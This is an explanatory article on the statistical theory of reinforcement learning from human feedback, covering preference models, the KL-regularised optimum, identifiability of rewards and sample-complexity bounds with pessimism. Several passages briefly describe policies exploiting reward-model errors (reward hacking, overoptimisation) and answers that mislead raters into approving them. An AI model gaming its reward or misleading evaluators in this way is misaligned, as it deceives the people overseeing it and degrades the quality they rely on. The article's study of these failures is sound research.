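# What theory establishes about RLHF as a way of controlling the quality of language model outputs, and where its guarantees stop

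## How RLHF works and what a guarantee about it says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers the model has produced, and developers use those comparisons to fit a second model that predicts how much people would like a given answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. The approach suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to specify. For example, most readers can tell which of two explanations is clearer, even though few could write a formula for clarity.

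Modern RLHF comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. Researchers then tried the method on summaries and short pieces of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied it to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

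### From comparisons to a reward model

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to follow requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers, adjusting its parameters until similar answers become likely. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is called a policy, and it assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible answers y. This first policy is the reference model, π_ref, and the starting point for the rest of the training.

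Because the policy is a distribution, developers can draw several different answers to the same prompt and ask raters, the people who judge answers for training, to compare them. Comparing answers is much less work than writing an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

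To turn comparisons into numbers, theorists assume that every answer has a true reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and that raters' choices are a noisy reading of it. The usual assumption about the noise is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

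The reward model is a learned function that gives each answer one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with a single output, and they fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the function under which the choices that raters actually made are most probable. With n comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, this means minimising

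loss(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 choose the first. The loss is then smallest when the reward gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on differences of features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

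The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change any predicted choice, so comparisons can show whether one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that answers written by contractors averaged 0.

### Optimising the policy

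The reward model then replaces the human raters. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely, since it may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. They subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, so that for each prompt the objective is

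J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the answers y come from the policy π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents it as a price: the policy may raise its reward, but it pays for making unlikely answers likely. The weight λ sets the price.

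This objective has an exact solution, and the shortest proof, in the appendix of *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), needs only a rearrangement. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define a new policy

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + λ log Z. Substitute this for r(y) in the objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

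J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise. So the unique best policy is π_opt, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

In this example, the reference model gives answer A with probability 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The formula yields the following policies.

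| KL weight λ | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With λ = 1, the best policy still gives the worst answer more than a quarter of the time. Always giving C would earn a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. This is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged (0.50) and much worse than the optimum (0.77). An answer with probability zero under the reference model keeps probability zero whatever its reward. The best policy depends on the rewards only through the ratio r/λ, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving λ. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect, because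 Z absorbs it, so the reward model's lack of a fixed zero point does no harm at this stage.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula statistically, with the reference model as a prior belief about which answer to give and exp(r/λ) in place of the evidence. The paper also cautions that PPO and related methods optimise substitutes for this objective, so real training only approximates the solution. The formula also omits a term in the objective for InstructGPT's main models, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

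How the policy reaches the optimum can also matter. Suppose developers train with weight λ, make the resulting policy the new reference model, and continue this way for k rounds in total. By the formula, this should produce the same policy as a single run with weight λ/k; two rounds at λ = 1 give the table's row for 0.5. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the two methods matched on the reward model's score, but the repeated resets achieved a significantly higher true reward. The closed form cannot explain that difference, so a theorem about π_opt at best approximately describes a trained model.

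### The method's place in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard pipeline, but adds that production teams keep updating their comparisons and reward models and seldom run the pipeline just once. A smaller share of training now depends on it, because developers often reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this throughout reinforcement learning. Every training prompt allowed an automatic check, so the developers could avoid using a reward model, whose noise might have dominated training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that preference training is good at shaping taste but poor at improving correctness.

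In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained an open model at Amazon in eight stages. They used RLHF last, to improve open-ended quality that no program can verify. They chose this order because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and running RLHF last shortens the time the policy spends optimising that reward. They used an existing open reward model and collected no new human comparisons. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 39% to 53%, as judged by another language model. They also describe Bradley–Terry scores as unbounded and noisy, and warn that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

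The largest laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks through which crowd workers help improve the company's models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data in its list of post-training data, as does Google's training-data summary for Gemini (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions data from users and human trainers, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but does not name RLHF. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions and data made by vendors, but has no entry for comparisons. Human preferences evidently still feed into the training of some leading models, but these statements are too short to show which loss or penalty a laboratory uses. The theory is therefore easier to compare with published recipes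 such as InstructGPT and Rufus-Air.

### What a guarantee states

Christiano and colleagues put the hope behind the method informally: if some reward function r generates a person's preferences, the trained agent ought to receive a high total reward according to r. A theorem replaces "ought to" and "high" with quantities. Its typical form is:

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n comparisons, suboptimality ≤ ε(n, δ, …)

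Suboptimality is the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. The bound ε shrinks as n grows. The dots stand for factors that make learning harder, such as a large family of candidate reward functions or comparisons that leave out the answers a good policy would give.

Such proofs commonly have two parts. The statistical part bounds the error of the reward model. In the example of 100 raters who split 73 to 27, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 0.23, and with 400 raters about 0.11. Quadrupling the data halves the error, and Liu and colleagues describe the same 1/√n rate for all the parameters of a Bradley–Terry model in large samples.

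The other part uses that error to bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most ε on every answer, and the learned policy is the one with the highest average score under that model. Its true reward is then at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least that of the truly best policy, which is in turn at least that policy's true reward minus ε. The learned policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. A KL penalty does not change the argument, because it subtracts the same amount from a policy's score and its true reward. The error bound is hard to guarantee on every answer, because comparisons provide little information about answers unlike any that raters saw. Much of the theory consists of ways to weaken this condition.

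A proved bound on suboptimality applies to an average over prompts and answers, so a policy with tiny suboptimality can still give a terrible answer to a rare question. The bound is also guaranteed only when the theorem's assumptions hold. If one fails, the policy may still turn out well, but the theorem is no longer a reason to expect that.

Most of the results rest on some version of five assumptions:

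1. Raters' choices follow a known formula, usually Bradley–Terry. Christiano and colleagues already had to amend it. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people slip even when one option is far better, whereas the formula makes such slips vanishingly rare.
2. One true reward lies behind all the comparisons. Liu and colleagues observe that the standard model implicitly gives every rater the same preferences.
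3. The true reward is realisable, meaning that it belongs to the family of functions that developers fit. If it does not, more data leads to the best available approximation, which may be a poor one.
4. The data cover good answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the supervised models, and the final policy was meant to give better answers than those.
5. The true reward is what we want. Ouyang and colleagues were careful on this point: their procedure aligns the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and they did not equate these with human values in general.

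Mathematics cannot establish the fifth, because a theorem takes the true reward as given. Whether high reward means a true or useful answer depends on facts about people and the world.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues surveyed the flaws of the whole procedure, which by their account relatively little public work had set out systematically. They sorted the problems by stage (collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and training the policy) and separated those that better practice could address from fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The tractable problems include choosing representative raters, careless mistakes, and raters seeing only part of the relevant information. The fundamental ones include tasks too hard for people to judge,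 and answers that mislead people into approving of them, since the reward model learns from approval and has no access to what is actually good.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues argue from examples and earlier experiments and prove no theorems. They concede that the line they draw between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. For instance, they class careless mistakes as tractable although nobody can eliminate them entirely. Their formal description of RLHF begins with a person whose desires are consistent with some reward function, which is the second assumption in the list for a single rater. They warn that this description does not match reality in several ways.

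## What a comparison reveals about a rater's preferences

Suppose one rater has stable preferences, knows everything relevant about the answers, and will compare any two of them as often as we like. Even in this case, the easiest for RLHF, comparisons reveal only part of the true reward. How much they reveal depends on what we assume about the rater's mistakes.

### Where the choice model comes from

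The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option makes an impression that varies around a fixed value from one occasion to the next, and that a person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. He assumed that this variation follows a normal distribution. Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula is equivalent to assuming that the difference between two impressions follows a logistic distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that the difference is logistic if the impressions vary independently around their fixed values and the variation has a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the same spread for every option.

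R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from a condition on the choices themselves. Suppose that no choice between two options is ever certain. Luce's independence condition requires the ratio of the probabilities of choosing a and b to stay the same whatever else is on offer. For every set S that contains both,

P(a from S) / P(b from S) = P(a from {a, b}) / P(b from {a, b})

It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the options available. With two options and the reward defined as the logarithm of the weight, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Odds also multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

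Near-duplicate answers violate Luce's condition. Suppose answer A explains something by an analogy, answer B uses a worked example, and a rater torn between them picks each half the time. A* is a copy of A with one misspelling corrected. Offered all three, the rater would presumably still choose B about half the time, but Luce's condition gives it roughly a third or less. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. A* might beat A 95% of the time, because the correction is the only difference between them, and still beat B only about half the time, because one misspelling hardly matters beside a difference in approach. Multiplying the odds of A* over A by the odds of A over B would instead predict that A* beats B 95% of the time.

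No set of rewards fits all three win rates. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards predict that B beats A 66% of the time, A* beats B 66% of the time, and A* beats A 79% of the time. So the reward model ranks B well above A, although the rater is indifferent between them, and more data would not correct this error.

### How noise reveals intensity

Where the Bradley–Terry model holds, unlimited comparisons determine the reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt. If the first answer wins with probability p, the gap is log( p / (1 − p) ), so the 73% win rate in the earlier example meant a gap of 0.99. Comparisons determine the rewards themselves only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt, so they cannot show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another.

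In tasks with several steps, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can do harm. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. But the agent then earns 1 point per step, so its best plan is never to reach the goal.

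The formula estimates the strength of a preference by how often the rater chooses the less preferred output. A rater who always prefers A to B produces the same data whether the gap in reward is 1 or 100, so the data show which is better but not by how much. Maximum likelihood then gives no finite estimate of the gap, because widening it always improves the fit. DPO has the same problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version, showing what remains undetermined about a reward after infinitely many comparisons of an agent's possible behaviours. If the rater's errors follow logistic noise of known strength, comparisons of complete runs from the start of a task determine the total reward of every run, up to a constant added to all of them. Comparisons without noise determine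 less, so a rater who makes errors of this kind reveals more than one who makes none. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the gaps.

Real training sets seldom contain a win rate for a given pair of answers. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models compensate by giving similar rewards to answers with similar features, so they in effect estimate a 73% win rate from many similar pairs. The distances they learn between rewards therefore depend on which answers the model treats as similar as well as on the rater.

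Noise in a rater's choices can reveal how far apart the rater places two answers, but so can error-free choices between gambles. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices between gambles satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and an independence condition different from Luce's) acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. If such a rater is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the rater places B exactly halfway between A and C. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between such gambles determine the total reward of each run up to an added constant and a scale factor. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers and were not asked to choose between gambles.

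Developers can also ask raters how much better one answer is. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer before training the reward model, which discards how strong the rater said the preference was.

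### Why scale and sharpness cannot be separated

Raters differ in how reliably they act on a given difference in quality. The usual way to express this is a sharpness β:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) )

When β = 0, the rater chooses at random, and when β is large, the rater almost always chooses the output with the higher reward. The probability of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the gap between the two rewards. A rater with β = 2 who sees a gap of 0.5 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as a rater with β = 1 who sees a gap of 1, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their theorems that β is known. The standard reward model avoids it by setting β to 1, so the reward gaps it learns are the rater's gaps multiplied by the rater's actual β.

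If the rater's sharpness β is the same everywhere, the learned rewards are too large or too small by a common factor, and developers can compensate by adjusting the KL weight λ, since the best policy depends only on r/λ. If β varies with the subject, the learned rewards can rank answers wrongly. Suppose that a factual error lowers the true reward by 2 units and clumsy style lowers it by 1, but that the rater has β = 0.5 when judging facts and β = 2 when judging style. A reward model trained on pairs that differ only in accuracy or only in style would then learn a penalty of 1 for the error and 2 for the clumsy style. It would score a polished answer with an error above a clumsy answer without one, contrary to what the rater wants. Direct comparisons between those two kinds of answer would reveal the contradiction, if the data contained enough of them.

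### What survives if the logistic formula is wrong

The sizes of the reward gaps depend on the logistic curve. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve, which gives different gaps for the same win rates. In the table, the gap for a 73% win rate is set to 1 under both models so that the other gaps can be compared.

| Win rate | Relative gap, logistic noise | Relative gap, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
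| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The choice of curve matters little when two answers are closely matched but a good deal when one almost always wins. In those lopsided cases, only a great many comparisons could distinguish a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one.

Sun and colleagues treat both sides of this issue: they prove that Bradley–Terry reward models converge when the formula is right, and argue that most of the formula is unnecessary anyway. Their convergence theorem takes the true reward to be a smooth function of d known numbers that describe each prompt and answer. It also requires that very lopsided pairs be rare, that the network have a suitable size and sparse, bounded weights, and that training come close to the best possible fit. The error in the predicted choice probabilities then shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors,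 in proportion to

n^( −(1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d) )

where n is the number of comparisons, s measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided pairs are. Take s = 2 and α = 1. With d = 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. With d = 1,000, which is a modest size for a language model's internal description of a text, it takes more than 10^75 times as much. The theorem establishes that the method works eventually, but it cannot explain why reward models are useful after tens of thousands of comparisons.

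Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare answers of fairly similar quality, because errors in predicted win probabilities matter more when one answer is much better than the other. A small error in a predicted win probability p produces an error in the reward gap that is larger by a factor of roughly 1/(p(1 − p)). The same error therefore distorts the gap about 25 times as much when p is near 99% as when it is near 50%.

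The argument against the formula assumes less than the formula does. It requires only that the rater picks the better answer with a probability that rises with the reward gap and never drops below one half. If that probability stays above one half whenever the rewards differ, the better answer wins most of its comparisons with the worse one, and enough data will reveal their order whatever the exact curve. Logistic and normal noise both meet these conditions. The near-duplicates don't fit them, because no single set of rewards makes A equal to B, B equal to A*, and A* better than A.

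Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order. They therefore tried a simpler method, which labels each answer as a winner or a loser, ignores which answer it was compared with, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. They compared these classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs with six base models and two sets of prompts, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

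The raters in these experiments were simulated and their errors followed the logistic formula, so the results do not show what happens when that formula fails. The Bradley–Terry models did worse even though their assumption was correct. Sun and colleagues suggest that an answer's overall chance of winning is easier to learn from noisy labels than its chance against each rival. Their formal guarantee is narrower than the informal argument, because it applies only if the learned ranking agrees with more than 85% of the rater's choices. In their default setting, the simulated rater chose the worse answer 28% to 30% of the time, so no ranking could agree that often.

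### Where order is not enough

Picking the best of 500 answers requires only their order, so the argument fits this use best. Optimising a policy with a KL penalty also requires the size of the differences between their rewards. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, the best policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. If B's reward is 1.9 instead, the order stays the same but the probabilities become 18%, 60% and 22%. A developer who knows only the order cannot tell which of these policies is right.

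How much better one outcome is than another also matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average only if the win exceeds 10. A rater who judges by outcomes and never errs will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so even infinitely many of these comparisons would not show which action is better.

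A language model that is unsure of a fact faces a similar choice between guessing and admitting that it does not know. A rater may prefer a right guess to an admission, and an admission to a wrong guess, but this order does not determine how sure the model should be before it guesses. Suppose a wrong guess is 10 units worse than an admission. If a right guess is 10 units better than an admission, the model should guess when it is more than 50% sure. If a right guess is only 1 unit better, the model should guess only when it is more than about 91% sure.

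### Rival accounts of what raters compare

So far we have assumed that the rater compares the total reward of what is shown. This assumption is doubtful for clips taken from a longer task. If a vehicle loses 1 point per step, two equally long clips of it have the same total reward, even if it moves towards its goal in one and away from it in the other. A rater who adds up the rewards would be indifferent between them, but most people would prefer the clip in which the vehicle moves towards its goal.

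Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge such clips by regret. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the regret of a clip is the best total reward available at its start, minus the reward collected during the clip, minus the best total still available at its end. A clip of perfect play has zero regret. The choice formula is still logistic, but it uses differences in regret instead of differences in reward. They proved that unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows this formula identify which policies are optimal, even if the rater makes no errors.

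Researchers tested whether regret predicts people's preferences better than summed reward, using a grid in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses points for each move. They taught people the rewards, let them drive the van, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the option that the person chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward, so neither model predicts individual choices well. When the researchers used each model to learn a reward from these data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often if there were few comparisons. With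 many comparisons, both models always succeeded.

The two models mostly coincide in ordinary chat training. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), they coincide when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and have no random transitions. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The models could differ if raters compared fragments of long conversations or of an agent's work.

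A developer can also try to get raters to choose as the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to different ways of giving preferences in similar grid worlds. Some saw each clip's score or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these, then compared clips in the same world or a new one. For a further group, only the question changed, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

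| Intervention | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same world | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new world | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every experiment, the choices of people who had not been steered were closer to the regret rule, which supports the earlier finding. Showing people the value that a rule computes had a large effect on how closely they followed it, for both rules, but real annotation projects cannot do this because it requires knowing the true reward. The other groups were tiny, and the significance tests treated choices as independent even though the same few people made dozens each.

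Conformity did not always lead to better learned rewards, either. People trained in the same world to use summed reward followed it much more closely than the control group did, yet the rewards learned from their choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify. The trained raters followed the rule despite rating their agreement with it at only 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, against 6.3 for those who had learned regret.

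### How much a wrong formula costs

Small departures from the assumed formula can have large effects on the inferred distances. If a rater follows Bradley–Terry but chooses at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no answer can win more than 95% of its comparisons. A developer who ignores the random choices will infer a gap of 0.9 when the true gap is 1, 2.93 when it is 7, and 2.94 when it is 20. The random choices preserve the order of the answers and move each win rate by at most five percentage points, but the error they cause in the reward has no upper limit.

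Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study more generally how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the rewards inferred from that behaviour. They show that small biases, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, a more accurate choice model gives a proportionately tighter bound on the reward error, so the model can be useful without being perfect. They support their conclusions with simulated and human data on control tasks.

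To infer what people want, it can matter more to know how they err than whether they err. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which a robot inferred rewards from people with various irrational habits. The standard assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise, harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that accounts for the short sight draws no conclusion about the larger reward, but one that assumes random noise infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more.

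A robot that learns from a person's choices can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some mistakes of this kind do much more damage than others. In the most extreme case, the robot treats the person's choice as the worst possible one under the true reward, and so infers the opposite of what they want. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this danger because the developer has a record of the two answers the rater saw.

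## How many comparisons it takes to learn a good policy

Even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and one true reward underlies every choice, developers have a limited number of comparisons, which cover some kinds of answer much more than others. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out how good a policy such data can guarantee. Later results mostly extend or amend theirs.

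They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)

For a language model, the features φ could be the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its final layer. Fitting the reward model then means estimating the d weights θ while φ stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues also cap the size of the features and the weights, which limits how large a reward can be.

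### How accurate the reward model becomes

Let gᵢ be the true reward gap between the two answers in comparison i, and ĝᵢ the gap that the fitted reward model predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood fit satisfies

√( (1/n) Σ (ĝᵢ − gᵢ)² ) ≤ (C/γ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where C is an unspecified constant. The left-hand side is the typical error in a predicted gap, averaged over the pairs that raters actually compared. The bound shrinks at the familiar 1/√n rate, and four times as many features double it.

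The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps that the caps allow. The slope is 1/4 when two answers are equally good, but only about 1/150 at a gap of 5. When one answer is much better than the other, win rates barely change with the gap, so the gap is hard to estimate from them.

Zhu and colleagues prove the bound by comparing the curvature of the loss with the noise in the data. Apart from the effect of noise, moving away from the true weights raises the loss by at least γ times the squared error. The noise comes from chance in the raters' choices, which pulls the fit in a random direction at each comparison. Over n comparisons these pulls mostly cancel, leaving noise of order √(d/n). Because the fitted weights have at least as low a loss as the true ones, γ times the squared error cannot exceed the error times the noise. Dividing both sides by γ times the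 error gives the bound.

The pairs in InstructGPT's data came from rankings, so they are not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that a fit to such pairs still converges at the same rate if raters rank answers by Luce's rule, choosing the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking instead makes better use of large samples, and it had the smaller error in their simulations with rankings of four and nine answers.

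### Why a good average fit can give a bad policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is to always give the answer it scores highest. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with one prompt and four answers in which this greedy policy fails no matter how many comparisons the reward model is trained on.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
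| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B and only one is between B and C. The many comparisons of A with B give an accurate estimate of the second weight, but the first weight has to be estimated from the single comparison of B with C. B wins that comparison 27% of the time even though C is better. When B wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is as large as the cap allows, which gives the estimates in the last column. The greedy policy then selects A, whose true reward is 1 lower than D's. The chance of this mistake does not fall as n grows, so the expected loss approaches 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove the weaker result that it is at least 0.1.

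Meanwhile, the reward model's average error shrinks as the bound guarantees. With 10,000 comparisons, the mistake of 2.36 in the first weight affects one pair in 10,000 and adds only about 0.02 to the typical error. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons of the same kind would do little to reveal this mistake, because nearly all of them would also compare A with B.

Averages over the data are a poor guide to the policy because optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores, which tend to include any that the reward model greatly overestimates. Large overestimates are most likely where data are sparse. Zhu and colleagues connect their example to overoptimisation, the fall in true reward that can occur while the reward model's score is still rising.

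However, coverage depends more on features than on individual answers. For example, nobody compared D with anything, but D differs from C in the same way that A differs from B, so we can still learn from the data how much better D is than C.

### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy by the worst case that the data leave open:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all the weights whose predicted gaps on the compared pairs differ from the fitted ones, on average, by no more than the error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights.
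3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weights in the set give it. Since comparisons reveal only differences, measure this reward relative to a fixed reference answer.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

With linear rewards, step 3 has a simple formula: take the policy's estimated reward and subtract the error bound multiplied by a coverage factor c(π). Let u be the policy's average features minus those of the reference answer, and xᵢ the difference in features between the two answers in comparison i. Then

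c(π) = the largest value, over all possible errors w in the weights, of |w·u| / √( (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ)² )

The factor is therefore the most by which an error on the policy's answers can exceed the typical error on the data. (If the comparisons leave some combination of features untouched, Zhu and colleagues add a small term to keep it finite.)

If C is the reference answer in the example, D's coverage factor is about 1, so its penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A's coverage factor is about √n, which cancels the improvement in the error bound, so its penalty never shrinks. As long as the set contains the true weights, the pessimistic value of A is at most −0.9, and the policy avoids it. The policy gives C, at a loss of 0.1, until the penalty on D falls below D's advantage over C of about 0.1, then switches to D. If the penalty were two standard errors, the switch would take about 1,600 comparisons.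 Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, and the pessimistic policy's loss shrank while the greedy policy's did not.

The general guarantee, with π* for the best policy, is

suboptimality ≤ (C/γ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · c(π*)

The pessimistic policy's true reward is at least its worst-case value, because the true weights are in the set. That value is at least as high as the best policy's worst-case value, because the method chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest. The best policy's worst-case value is below its true reward by at most twice its penalty, and the constant includes this factor of two. The argument in the first section required a small error on every possible answer, whereas this one requires the data to cover only the best policy. It also works for any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data cover a merely decent policy,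 the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as that one or better.

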